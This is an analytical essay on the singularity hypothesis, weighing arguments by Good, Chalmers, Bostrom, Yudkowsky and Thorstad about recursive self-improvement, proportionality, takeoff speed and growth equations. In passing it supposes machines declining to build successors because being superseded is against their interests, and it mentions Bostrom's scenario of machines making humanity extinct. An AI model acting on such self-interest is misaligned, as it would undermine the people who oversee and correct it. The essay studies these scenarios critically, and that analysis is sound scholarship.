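# The singularity hypothesis: whether self-improving machine intelligence would transform human reasoning and evolution

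## What the singularity hypothesis says

The singularity hypothesis holds that machines will improve machines, making machine intelligence grow at an accelerating rate until human history changes fundamentally. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea from the 1950s onward, but academic philosophers and AI researchers mostly left it to internet forums, popular books and workshops. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers regretted this neglect and suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. The hypothesis has since gained academic defenders and critics. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, counts Chalmers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell among the defenders. He argues that the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

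### Good's argument

Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records. The statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM lecture, proposed putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, at which point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that everyone now cites. It runs roughly as follows:

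1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion".
5. Conclusion: once an ultraintelligent machine exists, machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

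Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Little of the later dispute concerns the first three lines. People may doubt that anybody will ever build such a machine, but any machine that fits the definition can design machines better than people do. The dispute is mainly about the step from "can design better machines" to "intelligence explodes". Good wrote in 1965 that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and the passage gives no further reason.

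Chalmers supplies part of the missing reasoning. The machine can design something more intelligent than the best machine people could design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. In its basic sense, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better system, which helps to build a better one still. The word "self" is used loosely, since Good's machine designs another machine and need not rewrite its own workings.

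Good's conclusion that there would be an intelligence explosion depends on the gains not shrinking too quickly and on each generation of machines taking little time to design. Neither condition follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If each generation improves on the last by half as much as the one before (ten points, then five, then two and a half), every machine is better than its maker, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. If each generation is instead 10 per cent better than its predecessor, fifty generations produce a more than hundredfold gain, but if each takes thirty years to design, that gain takes 1,500 years, which is too slow to be called an explosion.

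Chalmers restates the argument in three stages. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. More generally, superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that, each absent "defeaters" such as disasters, a lack of interest, or people actively preventing it. He lets "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades, which is cautious for this subject. Good, for example, expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Missed dates like this count against forecasts of when such a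 machine will arrive, but they don't settle what would happen once it did.

### The general form

Good's argument is one of several singularity hypotheses. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), distinguish a scenario in which software minds improve themselves in a runaway reaction from one in which people enhance their own abilities until a posthuman race appears. Thorstad adopts a definition from Eden and colleagues that covers both. Under this definition, a singularity hypothesis is the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. Eden (2016), on the *Singularity Hypotheses* website, gives a slightly narrower definition, consisting of superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, which specifies what kind of thing is growing.

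Stating the hypothesis in this form is useful because accelerating growth and a break in human affairs can each occur without the other. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades while human affairs remained recognisable. A nuclear war would cause a break without accelerating intelligence. Anyone who defends the hypothesis therefore has to explain how the growth would lead to the break, including how much growth would be required.

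The singularity hypothesis usually requires machines to become far more intelligent than humans. Thorstad cites the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a general intelligence a hundred to a thousand times greater than the human level. Descriptions of the resulting break range from hopeful to grim. In Chalmers's hopeful version, machines become able to copy living people into digital form. In Bostrom's grim one, they can make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will. A world in which machines matched the best human scientists and then stopped improving would be strange, but it would not confirm the hypothesis as these authors state it.

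### Three ideas under one name

The word "singularity" is older than Good's argument and did not originally refer to intelligent machines. In mathematics, it is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example by growing without limit. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as they were. Ulam does not make clear which of them chose the word.

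Since then, the term "singularity" has referred to three ideas. Chalmers reports a taxonomy by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that assigns each idea to one of the main writers: the intelligence explosion to Good, the "event horizon" to Vernor Vinge and accelerating change to Ray Kurzweil.

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, introduced the term in its present sense in 1983 and popularized it with a later essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In the essay he describes a limit on prediction, arguing that once there are minds greater than human ones, the old models of how events unfold "must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had felt this first. They had once set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, and now found that careful extrapolation ran into "an opaque wall across the future" quite soon. Vinge read von Neumann as having ordinary technical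 progress in mind, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody could properly absorb. He allowed that such intelligence could come from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or improved human biology, as well as from a separate machine.

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the singularity with a book in 2005. Eden and colleagues call the reasoning behind his idea the Argument from Acceleration, which holds that technological progress has been speeding up for a long time and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. The argument relies on extrapolating curves in computing and economics.

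Evidence for one of these ideas does not necessarily support the others. A chart showing computing power rising steadily for fifty years is direct evidence for Kurzweil's idea. It supports Good's only if there is reason to think the curve will steepen when machines take over the design work. It fits poorly with Vinge's, because reliably extending the trend past the arrival of superhuman minds would mean predicting part of a future he considered unpredictable. People still use the term "singularity" loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was happening now and described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's idea than to Good's.

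Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity" by strength. In a loose sense, the word covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means speed and intelligence going to infinity. He uses a moderate sense, in which an intelligence explosion occurs through Good's mechanism, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity. Thorstad calls this perhaps the best-known form of the hypothesis and directs his criticism at it.

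### What "accelerating" means

Four patterns of growth recur in the debate. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then levels off below a ceiling. In the table, each quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years. The linear one gains half a unit a year, the exponential one doubles every two years, the hyperbolic one takes half as long for each doubling as for the last, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 4.

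| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 40 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | no value | 4.0 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | no value | 4.0 |

The hyperbolic column has no values after year four because the doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and that series adds up to four years. Yudkowsky used this series in 1996, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. In his example, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves programs running on the computers. When the hardware becomes twice as fast, two years of work take one calendar year. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He grants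 that the laws of physics would stop such a process short of infinity, but thinks it could go far beyond the human level first.

Thorstad points out that the growth pattern the hypothesis requires depends on how one measures a growth rate. Exponential growth accelerates if the rate is the amount added each year, but if the rate is the percentage added each year, exponential growth is steady and only something like hyperbolic growth accelerates. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold; if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. On Thorstad's reading, most authors have something faster in mind, and the most common model is hyperbolic. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18.

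Other definitions are weaker. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. This seems a fairer standard for judging the hypothesis. A proof that nothing physical grows without limit would rule out the singularity in the strict sense, but it wouldn't refute Good's claim if the limit were far enough above human intelligence.

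The question is hard to settle by looking at a chart because the four curves in the table stay within about a fifth of a unit of each other for the first two years, and slightly noisy data could fit any of them. Thorstad's cautionary example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model, a hyperbola fitted to population growth, predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the 2019 projection Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that defenders must show that fast growth will persist while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, not just that growth is fast now.

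### What is supposed to be growing

The hypothesis treats intelligence as a quantity. Good defined his machine by comparison, as one that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. That comparison can rank one machine above another, but it does not measure intelligence. Chalmers makes the stronger assumption that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system. He stipulates that only behaviour counts, so a machine with superintelligent outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious, and that running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent. Vinge similarly distinguished speed from intelligence, doubting that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce one human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

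Critics have raised several objections to the assumption, and Chalmers lists the main ones himself. There may be no single property that deserves to be called intelligence. People and machines may instead have many abilities that vary independently, so one system could be far ahead of another at proving theorems but behind it at running a laboratory. Or such properties may exist, but there may be no way to measure and compare them across very different systems.

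The measurement problem is most serious for the growth claims. Saying that one machine is a thousand times as intelligent as another requires a scale with a meaningful zero and equal units, like the scale for length but unlike a ranking of chess players. Without one, the shape of the curve depends partly on how intelligence is counted, and the exponential column of the table becomes a straight line if one counts doublings instead of units. Thorstad mentions a claim that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown thirty-three million times in fifty years, and reasonably asks what notion of intelligence could make that true and still support the argument. One candidate he mentions comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, allowing for what a system already knew and how much practice it had. Chollet proposed a set of puzzles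 as the test, but a test with a top score of 100 per cent cannot register a thousandfold improvement over a person who already scores well on it.

Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument so that he can dispute the claims about growth rates, and he allows that defenders may be able to rebuild the argument without it. The definition still matters, and not only for measurement, because Good's argument assumes that intelligence is what makes a designer good at designing machines, and Vinge's assumes that it is what lets a species remake its world. Vinge says the "precise cause" of the coming change will be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and his best analogy is the human past. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

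Besides intelligence, however, humans had hands, language, inherited techniques and other people to trade with. A machine that designs machines would likewise depend on chip factories, electricity and experiments that take time to run. The positions differ on whether intelligence is the cause of the transition or only one of its causes. If it is the cause, a large enough gain in machine intelligence will transform everything else, but if it is one of several, the slowest of the others could limit the effect of that gain.

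## The case that self-improving intelligence is enough

To argue that intelligence would cause the transition, one must show that gains in machine intelligence would keep producing further gains until machines were far more intelligent than people, and that the abilities that change the world, such as doing science or running an economy, would rise along with intelligence. Chalmers gives the most careful argument for both claims. Bostrom adds an account of how fast the process would run, and Yudkowsky proposes a way to test such accounts against history.

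### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers argues separately for each of his three steps, so an opponent has to say which one fails. The first step leads to a machine as intelligent as an average human. He relies mainly on brain emulation, a simulation of a brain close enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was willing to allow about three centuries for this.

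His second argument for the same step is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In his reply, he gives this argument only a supporting role, partly because of an objection from Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live somewhere it did evolve, so we may learn little about the odds from the fact that it evolved on Earth.

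The second step, to a machine more intelligent than any human, depends on how people reach the first. Chalmers expects them to use an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't refine the process to have ever more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem extendible to him. If emulation comes first, he thinks the emulated researchers would help find one of these other methods.

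The third step makes Good's argument precise. Suppose the first machine to surpass people is more intelligent than its makers by some ratio, say 1.1. If it can build a successor that surpasses it by at least the same ratio, and every later machine can do likewise, the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence. Chalmers identifies the main assumption here as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could then design a system 10 per cent more intelligent than any its designer could produce.

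The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, since each machine must beat its maker by at least the fixed amount. That is correct, but McDermott's worry then applies to the claim that machines can keep improving by that amount, which someone who expects shrinking gains will deny.

Chalmers lets a defender restrict the thesis to one class of systems, one size of step, and a limited run of perhaps a hundred generations. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence on some suitable measure, 49 successive increases of 10 per cent are enough to reach it. The measure has to fit the ordinary sense of "intelligence" because, as he concedes, a logarithmic rescaling would make the same sequence of machines fail the test. He needs another premise to show that superintelligence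 would arrive soon and not just eventually, and suggests that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

Critics who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable property might reject this argument, so Chalmers restates it for any ability G (his example is programming ability) that meets two conditions. First, people must be able to create a system with more G than they have. Second, whenever one system has more G than another, its ability to create systems with G must be greater by at least the same ratio. Suppose people build a system with 1.1 times their own G. Its ability to create systems with G is then at least 1.1 times theirs, so it can build a system with at least 1.1 times its own G, and each new system can do the same.

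An explosion in programming ability would matter little if it changed nothing else, so he adds a second ability, H, that people care about. H needn't keep pace with G, as long as any given level of H can be reached with a high enough G. If a hundredfold gain in scientific ability required a thousandfold gain in programming ability, rather than a hundredfold one, it would take 73 steps of 10 per cent instead of 49.

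Chalmers weakens the link further by allowing that the system with high G might lack H itself but be able to build systems that have it. A brilliant programmer with no gift for chemistry, for example, might still write a program that is good at it. This weaker link covers more of what people want from advanced machines than one might expect, though Chalmers finds it easier to believe for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

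The restatement removes the dependence on general intelligence, but it keeps the proportionality thesis as the second condition on G. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much depends on that condition. Suppose people train a superteacher, someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that nobody expects. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would probably bring diminishing returns. The cases do differ, because a machine designer can change the system that learns as well as what it is taught. But the two arguments have the same form, so Good's argument needs support from evidence about machine design.

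### The evidence for proportionality

Chalmers offers little evidence of that kind. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation's abilities by more than 10 per cent. He then points out that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing important, even though he takes the difference in their design abilities to be relatively small.

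Thorstad calls this the observational argument and makes two objections. The first is that it relies on a single point in time that favours its conclusion. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries still remained. Sceptics can agree that small differences between designers mattered enormously in the 1940s and still expect returns to fall later.

His second objection is that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design computers. The example still fails if design ability replaces intelligence throughout. The computers Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievements are a reason to think his design ability was far above average, in which case the starting difference was not small.

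A defender can fairly object that Thorstad makes the proportionality thesis broader than it needs to be. Thorstad quotes it as a claim about what increases in intelligence always do, omitting a parenthesis in which Chalmers allows that only "increases of a certain sort" may count. The restricted version needs to hold only for one kind of system, over a few dozen steps. Chalmers also did not regard the Turing comparison as a proof. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, and claims only that proportionality has some plausibility. In his reply to commentators, he says he was mildly disappointed that none of them had taken up the thesis.

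Thorstad seems to be right about the evidence. A few dozen steps of 10 per cent is far fewer than infinitely many, but it is still a long run for any research programme to sustain without the steps getting harder. One favourable observation at the start cannot support the claim that such a run would continue. That claim requires observations of several successive generations of machines, with some measure of how much each contributed to designing the next, and no machines that could have provided them existed when Chalmers wrote.

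### Obstacles and defeaters

Besides diminishing returns, Chalmers considers several other ways the explosion might fail. Human intelligence might already be near the upper limit, but he finds this unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had recently produced the best possible mind. People might also be just short of the intelligence needed to build anything smarter than themselves, though he takes existing progress in programming as some reason to doubt this. Finally, a gradual search might get stuck at a design that no small change improves. He replies that designers can notice a promising but quite different kind of design and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

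Even if machines could improve themselves, what Chalmers calls a defeater might stop them. Besides disasters, he considers shortages of energy or money, since most natural feedback loops run out of resources. He thinks a lack of will or a deliberate ban is more likely than any of these. Either people or the machines themselves might be unwilling. The machines might decline to build their successors because people designed them to decline, or because they concluded that being superseded was against their interests.

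Chalmers reports that cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, in a discussion with him, that the American government would not attempt a ban, because it would make a foreign power more likely to develop the technology first. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) essentially accepts Chalmers's analysis and also names disinclination as the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though not a very likely one.

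Chalmers's conclusion assumes there are no defeaters, which he defines as things that prevent a system from using an ability it has. The conclusion is still substantive because this definition doesn't cover a system that never had the ability. Someone who expects an international ban can therefore accept his whole argument, but someone who expects diminishing returns cannot.

### Bostrom's equation

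Even if every machine builds a better one, the process could take centuries. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the transition from a machine about as capable as one human adult to a machine vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable but possible.

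His analysis starts from one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom grants that the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its quantities. It is useful because it separates two reasons progress might be fast: a lot of effort goes in, or each unit of effort achieves a lot.

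The effort to improve the machine comes from the machine itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. At first, people supply nearly all of this effort. The "crossover" comes when the machine contributes more than everyone else. From then on, whatever makes the machine more capable also increases the effort to improve it.

Bostrom illustrates this with an example in three stages:

1. Before the crossover, people apply a constant effort, *c*, and the machine's intelligence, *I*, doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce doublings only if each unit of improvement gets cheaper as the machine improves. Recalcitrance is therefore 1/*I*, and the growth rate is *c* ÷ (1/*I*), or *cI*.
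2. The machine devotes all its intelligence to improving itself, and he measures intelligence in units that make its contribution equal to *I*. At the crossover *I* equals *c*, so the total effort is twice what it was.
3. After the crossover the growth rate is (*c* + *I*)*I*.

The last equation implies that the machine reaches *x* times its crossover level after 18 × log₂(2*x* ÷ (1 + *x*)) months. For *x* = 2 this is 7.5 months, the figure Thorstad reports. As *x* grows without limit, the time approaches 18 months.

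The simplest hyperbola with the same endpoint, in which the growth rate is just *I*², would first double at nine months. The difference is due to the people, who supply half the effort at the crossover and so shorten the first doubling, even though their share soon becomes negligible. Bostrom says the machine grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, which is slightly too early. His equation gives about 260-fold growth by then and reaches a thousandfold at 17.97 months, about two days later.

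Most of the speed in this example comes from Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance keeps falling. The table shows how long the machine would take under that assumption and under two others, with the same effort and growth rate at the crossover in all three cases.

| Multiple of crossover level | Recalcitrance falls as 1/*I* (Bostrom) | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I* |
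|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 10 | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 15.8 years |
| 100 | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 | 18.0 months | 13.5 years | about 2,150 years |

In every column the machine does nearly all the work of improving itself by the end, so self-improvement alone doesn't determine whether there is an explosion. Bostrom presents his example as an illustration and claims only that the feedback tends strongly to make a takeoff faster. He also thinks growth could start much faster than one doubling in 18 months, perhaps doubling every few seconds where improvement requires only software changes. A faster start would shrink every entry in the table by the same factor, but the contrast between the columns would remain.

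Bostrom chooses falling recalcitrance because a doubling of intelligence every 18 months under constant effort would roughly match Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power, combined with advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since by one economic estimate the research needed to sustain Moore's law grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He adds that intelligence has not doubled whenever hardware did, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

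The growth in research effort weakens the argument less than he suggests. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed per unit of improvement, and a late doubling adds far more units than an early one. If transistor counts doubled every two years over that period, the number of transistors added each year grew about three-million-fold while research effort grew eighteenfold. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. A decline that large would still produce faster-than-exponential growth in Bostrom's equation, if transistor counts were a fair measure of intelligence and of a machine's ability to do research.

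Thorstad also argues that they are not a fair measure, which is harder to answer. The smaller the gain in intelligence from each doubling of hardware, the less the history of chips supports the first column of the table over the other two. A defender would have to show that recalcitrance is falling for some measure of what machines can do.

### Reasons to expect easy gains

Bostrom's argument does not depend entirely on Moore's law. He also argues that improvement could become easier at about the point where machines match people. He says a task need not get steadily harder, and compares research to a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy at the edges, hard in the middle and easy again when few pieces are left.

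Some of his reasons concern algorithms. If an otherwise adequate system lacked only one key insight, finding it might take the system from below the human level to far above it. Or a machine might have two ways of solving problems, specialized techniques and a general reasoning ability that at first gives worse answers. Improvements to the general ability would make no visible difference until its answers became the better ones. The whole machine would then improve as fast as the general ability had been improving all along.

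He also borrows a point from Yudkowsky. People think of the least and most intelligent humans as far apart, but on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two would be close together. A machine improving steadily along this wider scale would seem merely stupid for years, then pass through the human range in a short time. This would explain why progress could appear to jump even if its rate had not changed. It does not explain why the machine should continue to a comparable distance beyond the most intelligent human.

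Bostrom expects scanning the first brain to be the hardest part of creating emulations, and it might require an industrial park full of machines. Programmers could then modify the emulation in software, trying out extra neurons or finding simpler models that do the same job. He also imagines another kind of AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed, and might master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A project could also buy more computers. If its program ran on a personal computer, a thousand times more computing power would cost about a million dollars, but the same increase would cost more if the program already needed a supercomputer. Bostrom calls unused resources like this text and hardware "overhangs", because they would be available in bulk as soon as a machine could use them.

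Thorstad finds the suggestions about emulation, reading and hardware plausible but says that Bostrom reads too much into them. New technologies often improve quickly at first, and Bostrom himself expects emulations to become harder to improve once programmers have fixed the obvious inefficiencies. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it "has only taken us so far". Thorstad thinks the suggestions about a single insight and a switch between ways of thinking merely restate the hope of an explosion, since Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

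A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, similarly objected that unused hardware and unread text can each provide only one burst of growth, and that projects had probably used up both already. This now looks right, at least for text. Developers train language models on much of the public internet well before the models match people in all areas, so a machine that reaches the human level this way will have no large stock of unread text left to learn from.

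Bostrom's best reply is that a burst of early gains may be enough if it carries a machine past the crossover, because the machine's own growing effort would then drive further improvement. Thorstad's remark about the library also overlooks that no single person has read it, and a mind that had could notice connections between fields that no specialist would. But after the burst, the machine would still be in one of the columns of the table, and the overhangs don't determine which.

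### Advantages of being software

Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that digital minds would have several advantages over human ones. A program can move to faster hardware, while a brain is limited by the speed of its neurons. Training a human researcher takes more than twenty years, but anyone with enough computers can copy a trained program immediately. A program's makers, or the program itself, can also edit its code, test the change and reverse it if it fails, which brain surgeons cannot do. Copies that start with the same goals could also cooperate without the bargaining and supervision that people need, provided their different experiences did not change those goals.

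Bostrom observes that managers have never had workers they could copy, reset or run at different speeds. Each copy could train in a different field. But he points out that in a competitive market, companies would bid up the price of computing until running one more copy cost about as much as the copy earned.

All these advantages increase the amount of research that machines could do, or reduce the amount lost to inefficiency. Thorstad accepts that machines may have better memories, learn faster and specialize less than people. He says his main doubt remains, because diminishing returns mean that the same amount of research brings less and less improvement, whoever does it.

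How far extra research could make up for this depends on how quickly improvements get harder. Suppose a human team takes a year to make a system 10 per cent better, and each further 10 per cent improvement takes twice as much work as the last. A workforce of copies that did a thousand times as much work as the team would make about ten improvements in a year, leaving the system 2.6 times as capable. If each improvement instead took only 10 per cent more work than the last, the same workforce would make 48, and the system would be almost a hundred times as capable. Returns diminish in both cases, so the advantages of software may produce anything from a useful gain to something close to superintelligence, even if Thorstad is right that research gets harder.

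Chalmers argues that these advantages could matter even if machines could not think much better than the best humans. Greater speed and greater numbers might still produce a system that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project, with hundreds of geniuses, achieved in five years. He thinks such a system would come close to his definition of superintelligence, being as far above people as people are above dogs, if not mice. The comparison works best for mathematics and software, since faster thinking alone could not have built the Manhattan Project's reactors and enrichment plants in a second.

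Hutter worries that speed alone may not amount to an intelligence explosion. If a whole society of software minds and its simulated surroundings ran faster by the same factor, its inhabitants would notice no change. Human observers would at first see thinking speed up, but would soon be unable to follow it. He asks whether an explosion has occurred if neither group experiences one. Chalmers replies that the speedup would probably be uneven, leaving the inhabitants with slower processes for comparison, and that changes in algorithms would make a difference in kind. Who experiences the explosion may not matter much for the singularity hypothesis, because a society that did a century of research in a month would alter human history if its results reached the outside world.

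### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky had argued for a rapid takeoff since the 1990s, and in 2008 he debated it online with the economist Robin Hanson. In the published volume of their debate, "foom" refers to an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. The volume also reprints *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later report in which Yudkowsky (2013) asks what would settle the matter. He observes that economists had proposed formulas for sudden accelerations in growth, but hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

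He identifies the main issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment. A machine, or the people building it, can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms to produce more thinking, some of which can go into finding the next improvement. Whether the process stops or grows explosively depends on how large those returns are and whether they persist from one round to the next.

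A small difference in returns can have a large effect. Suppose each round of improvement makes possible another round 0.9 times as large. The gains continue forever but never total more than ten times the first. If each round is instead 1.1 times as large as the last, the total passes ten times the first gain by the eighth round and then grows without limit. After five rounds the two totals are about 4.1 and 6.1 times the first gain, so rough early measurements might not distinguish the two processes.

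Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down its return-on-investment curve, stating how much improvement it expects from a given investment at each level of ability. Past observations could then rule out some of the curves. He considers evidence such as the progress of chess programs and the evolution of human ancestors, and devotes much of his report to disagreements about how to interpret it.

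Any curve of intelligence growth would need stated units, as chess ratings show. On the standard scale, a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one at any level, so if a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises steadily while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

The history of chips is also limited as evidence because the engineers who kept Moore's law going for half a century had better computers each decade but the same kind of brain. Their record shows what a roughly fixed type of researcher got from additional effort, and the growth in research effort suggests that each doubling took more work than the last. A proponent can fairly reply that this is the wrong test, because Good's argument concerns researchers who themselves improve with each generation of machines. But then the record cannot supply the missing evidence for proportionality.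 A return curve requires both the effort needed for the next improvement and the amount of additional research an improved machine can do. Chip history supplies only the first, so it cannot show whether research capacity would rise fast enough to outpace the effort required.

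## When feedback produces an explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it mostly use the same mathematics, which economists developed to describe technological progress in general. One equation combines both parts of a return curve, so the two groups disagree about the size of an exponent and whether it stays the same as machines improve.

### The basic equation

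Let *A* be the capability of an AI system on some numerical scale. The usual model is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which capability rises, *k* sets the pace, and *r* determines how strongly capability affects further progress. If *r* is 0, capability has no effect on progress and grows linearly. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of progress, so growth is exponential. Doubling capability less than doubles the rate if *r* is between 0 and 1, and more than doubles it if *r* is above 1. Bostrom's assumptions of falling, constant and rising recalcitrance correspond to *r* values of 2, 1 and 0 once the machine does nearly all the work.

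In the table, capability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, so all three systems initially grow at 50 per cent a year.

| Years elapsed | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 7 | 12 | 33 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 16 | 55 | no value |
| 16 | 81 | 2,981 | no value |

Every system in the table helps to improve itself. In the first column, this help adds proportionally less as the system becomes more capable, and by year eight the growth rate has halved to 25 per cent. Capability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the third column, the growth rate has doubled by year four, and capability passes every finite level before year eight, where the curve has a vertical asymptote.

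The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls growth of this kind singular. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity. Exponential models of animal populations also fail eventually, when food or space runs out, but they describe the early years well. A hyperbola might likewise fit an intelligence explosion for a short time but over a very large range of capability.

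The date of the asymptote depends heavily on the exponent *r*. With the same starting point and pace, the asymptote comes after 4 years if *r* is 1.5, after 20 years if *r* is 1.1 and after 40 years if *r* is 1.05. If we know only that *r* is a little above 1, we can't predict the date of the explosion well.

### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models of AI research mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological growth:

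dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's version, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers working at once make only about 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling the level of technology raises the yearly gain by only 41 per cent, so the percentage growth rate falls.

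With a constant number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is always less than 1, so growth slows. Jones explained the steady growth of actual economies by arguing that better technology had allowed the population, and with it the supply of researchers, to grow exponentially.

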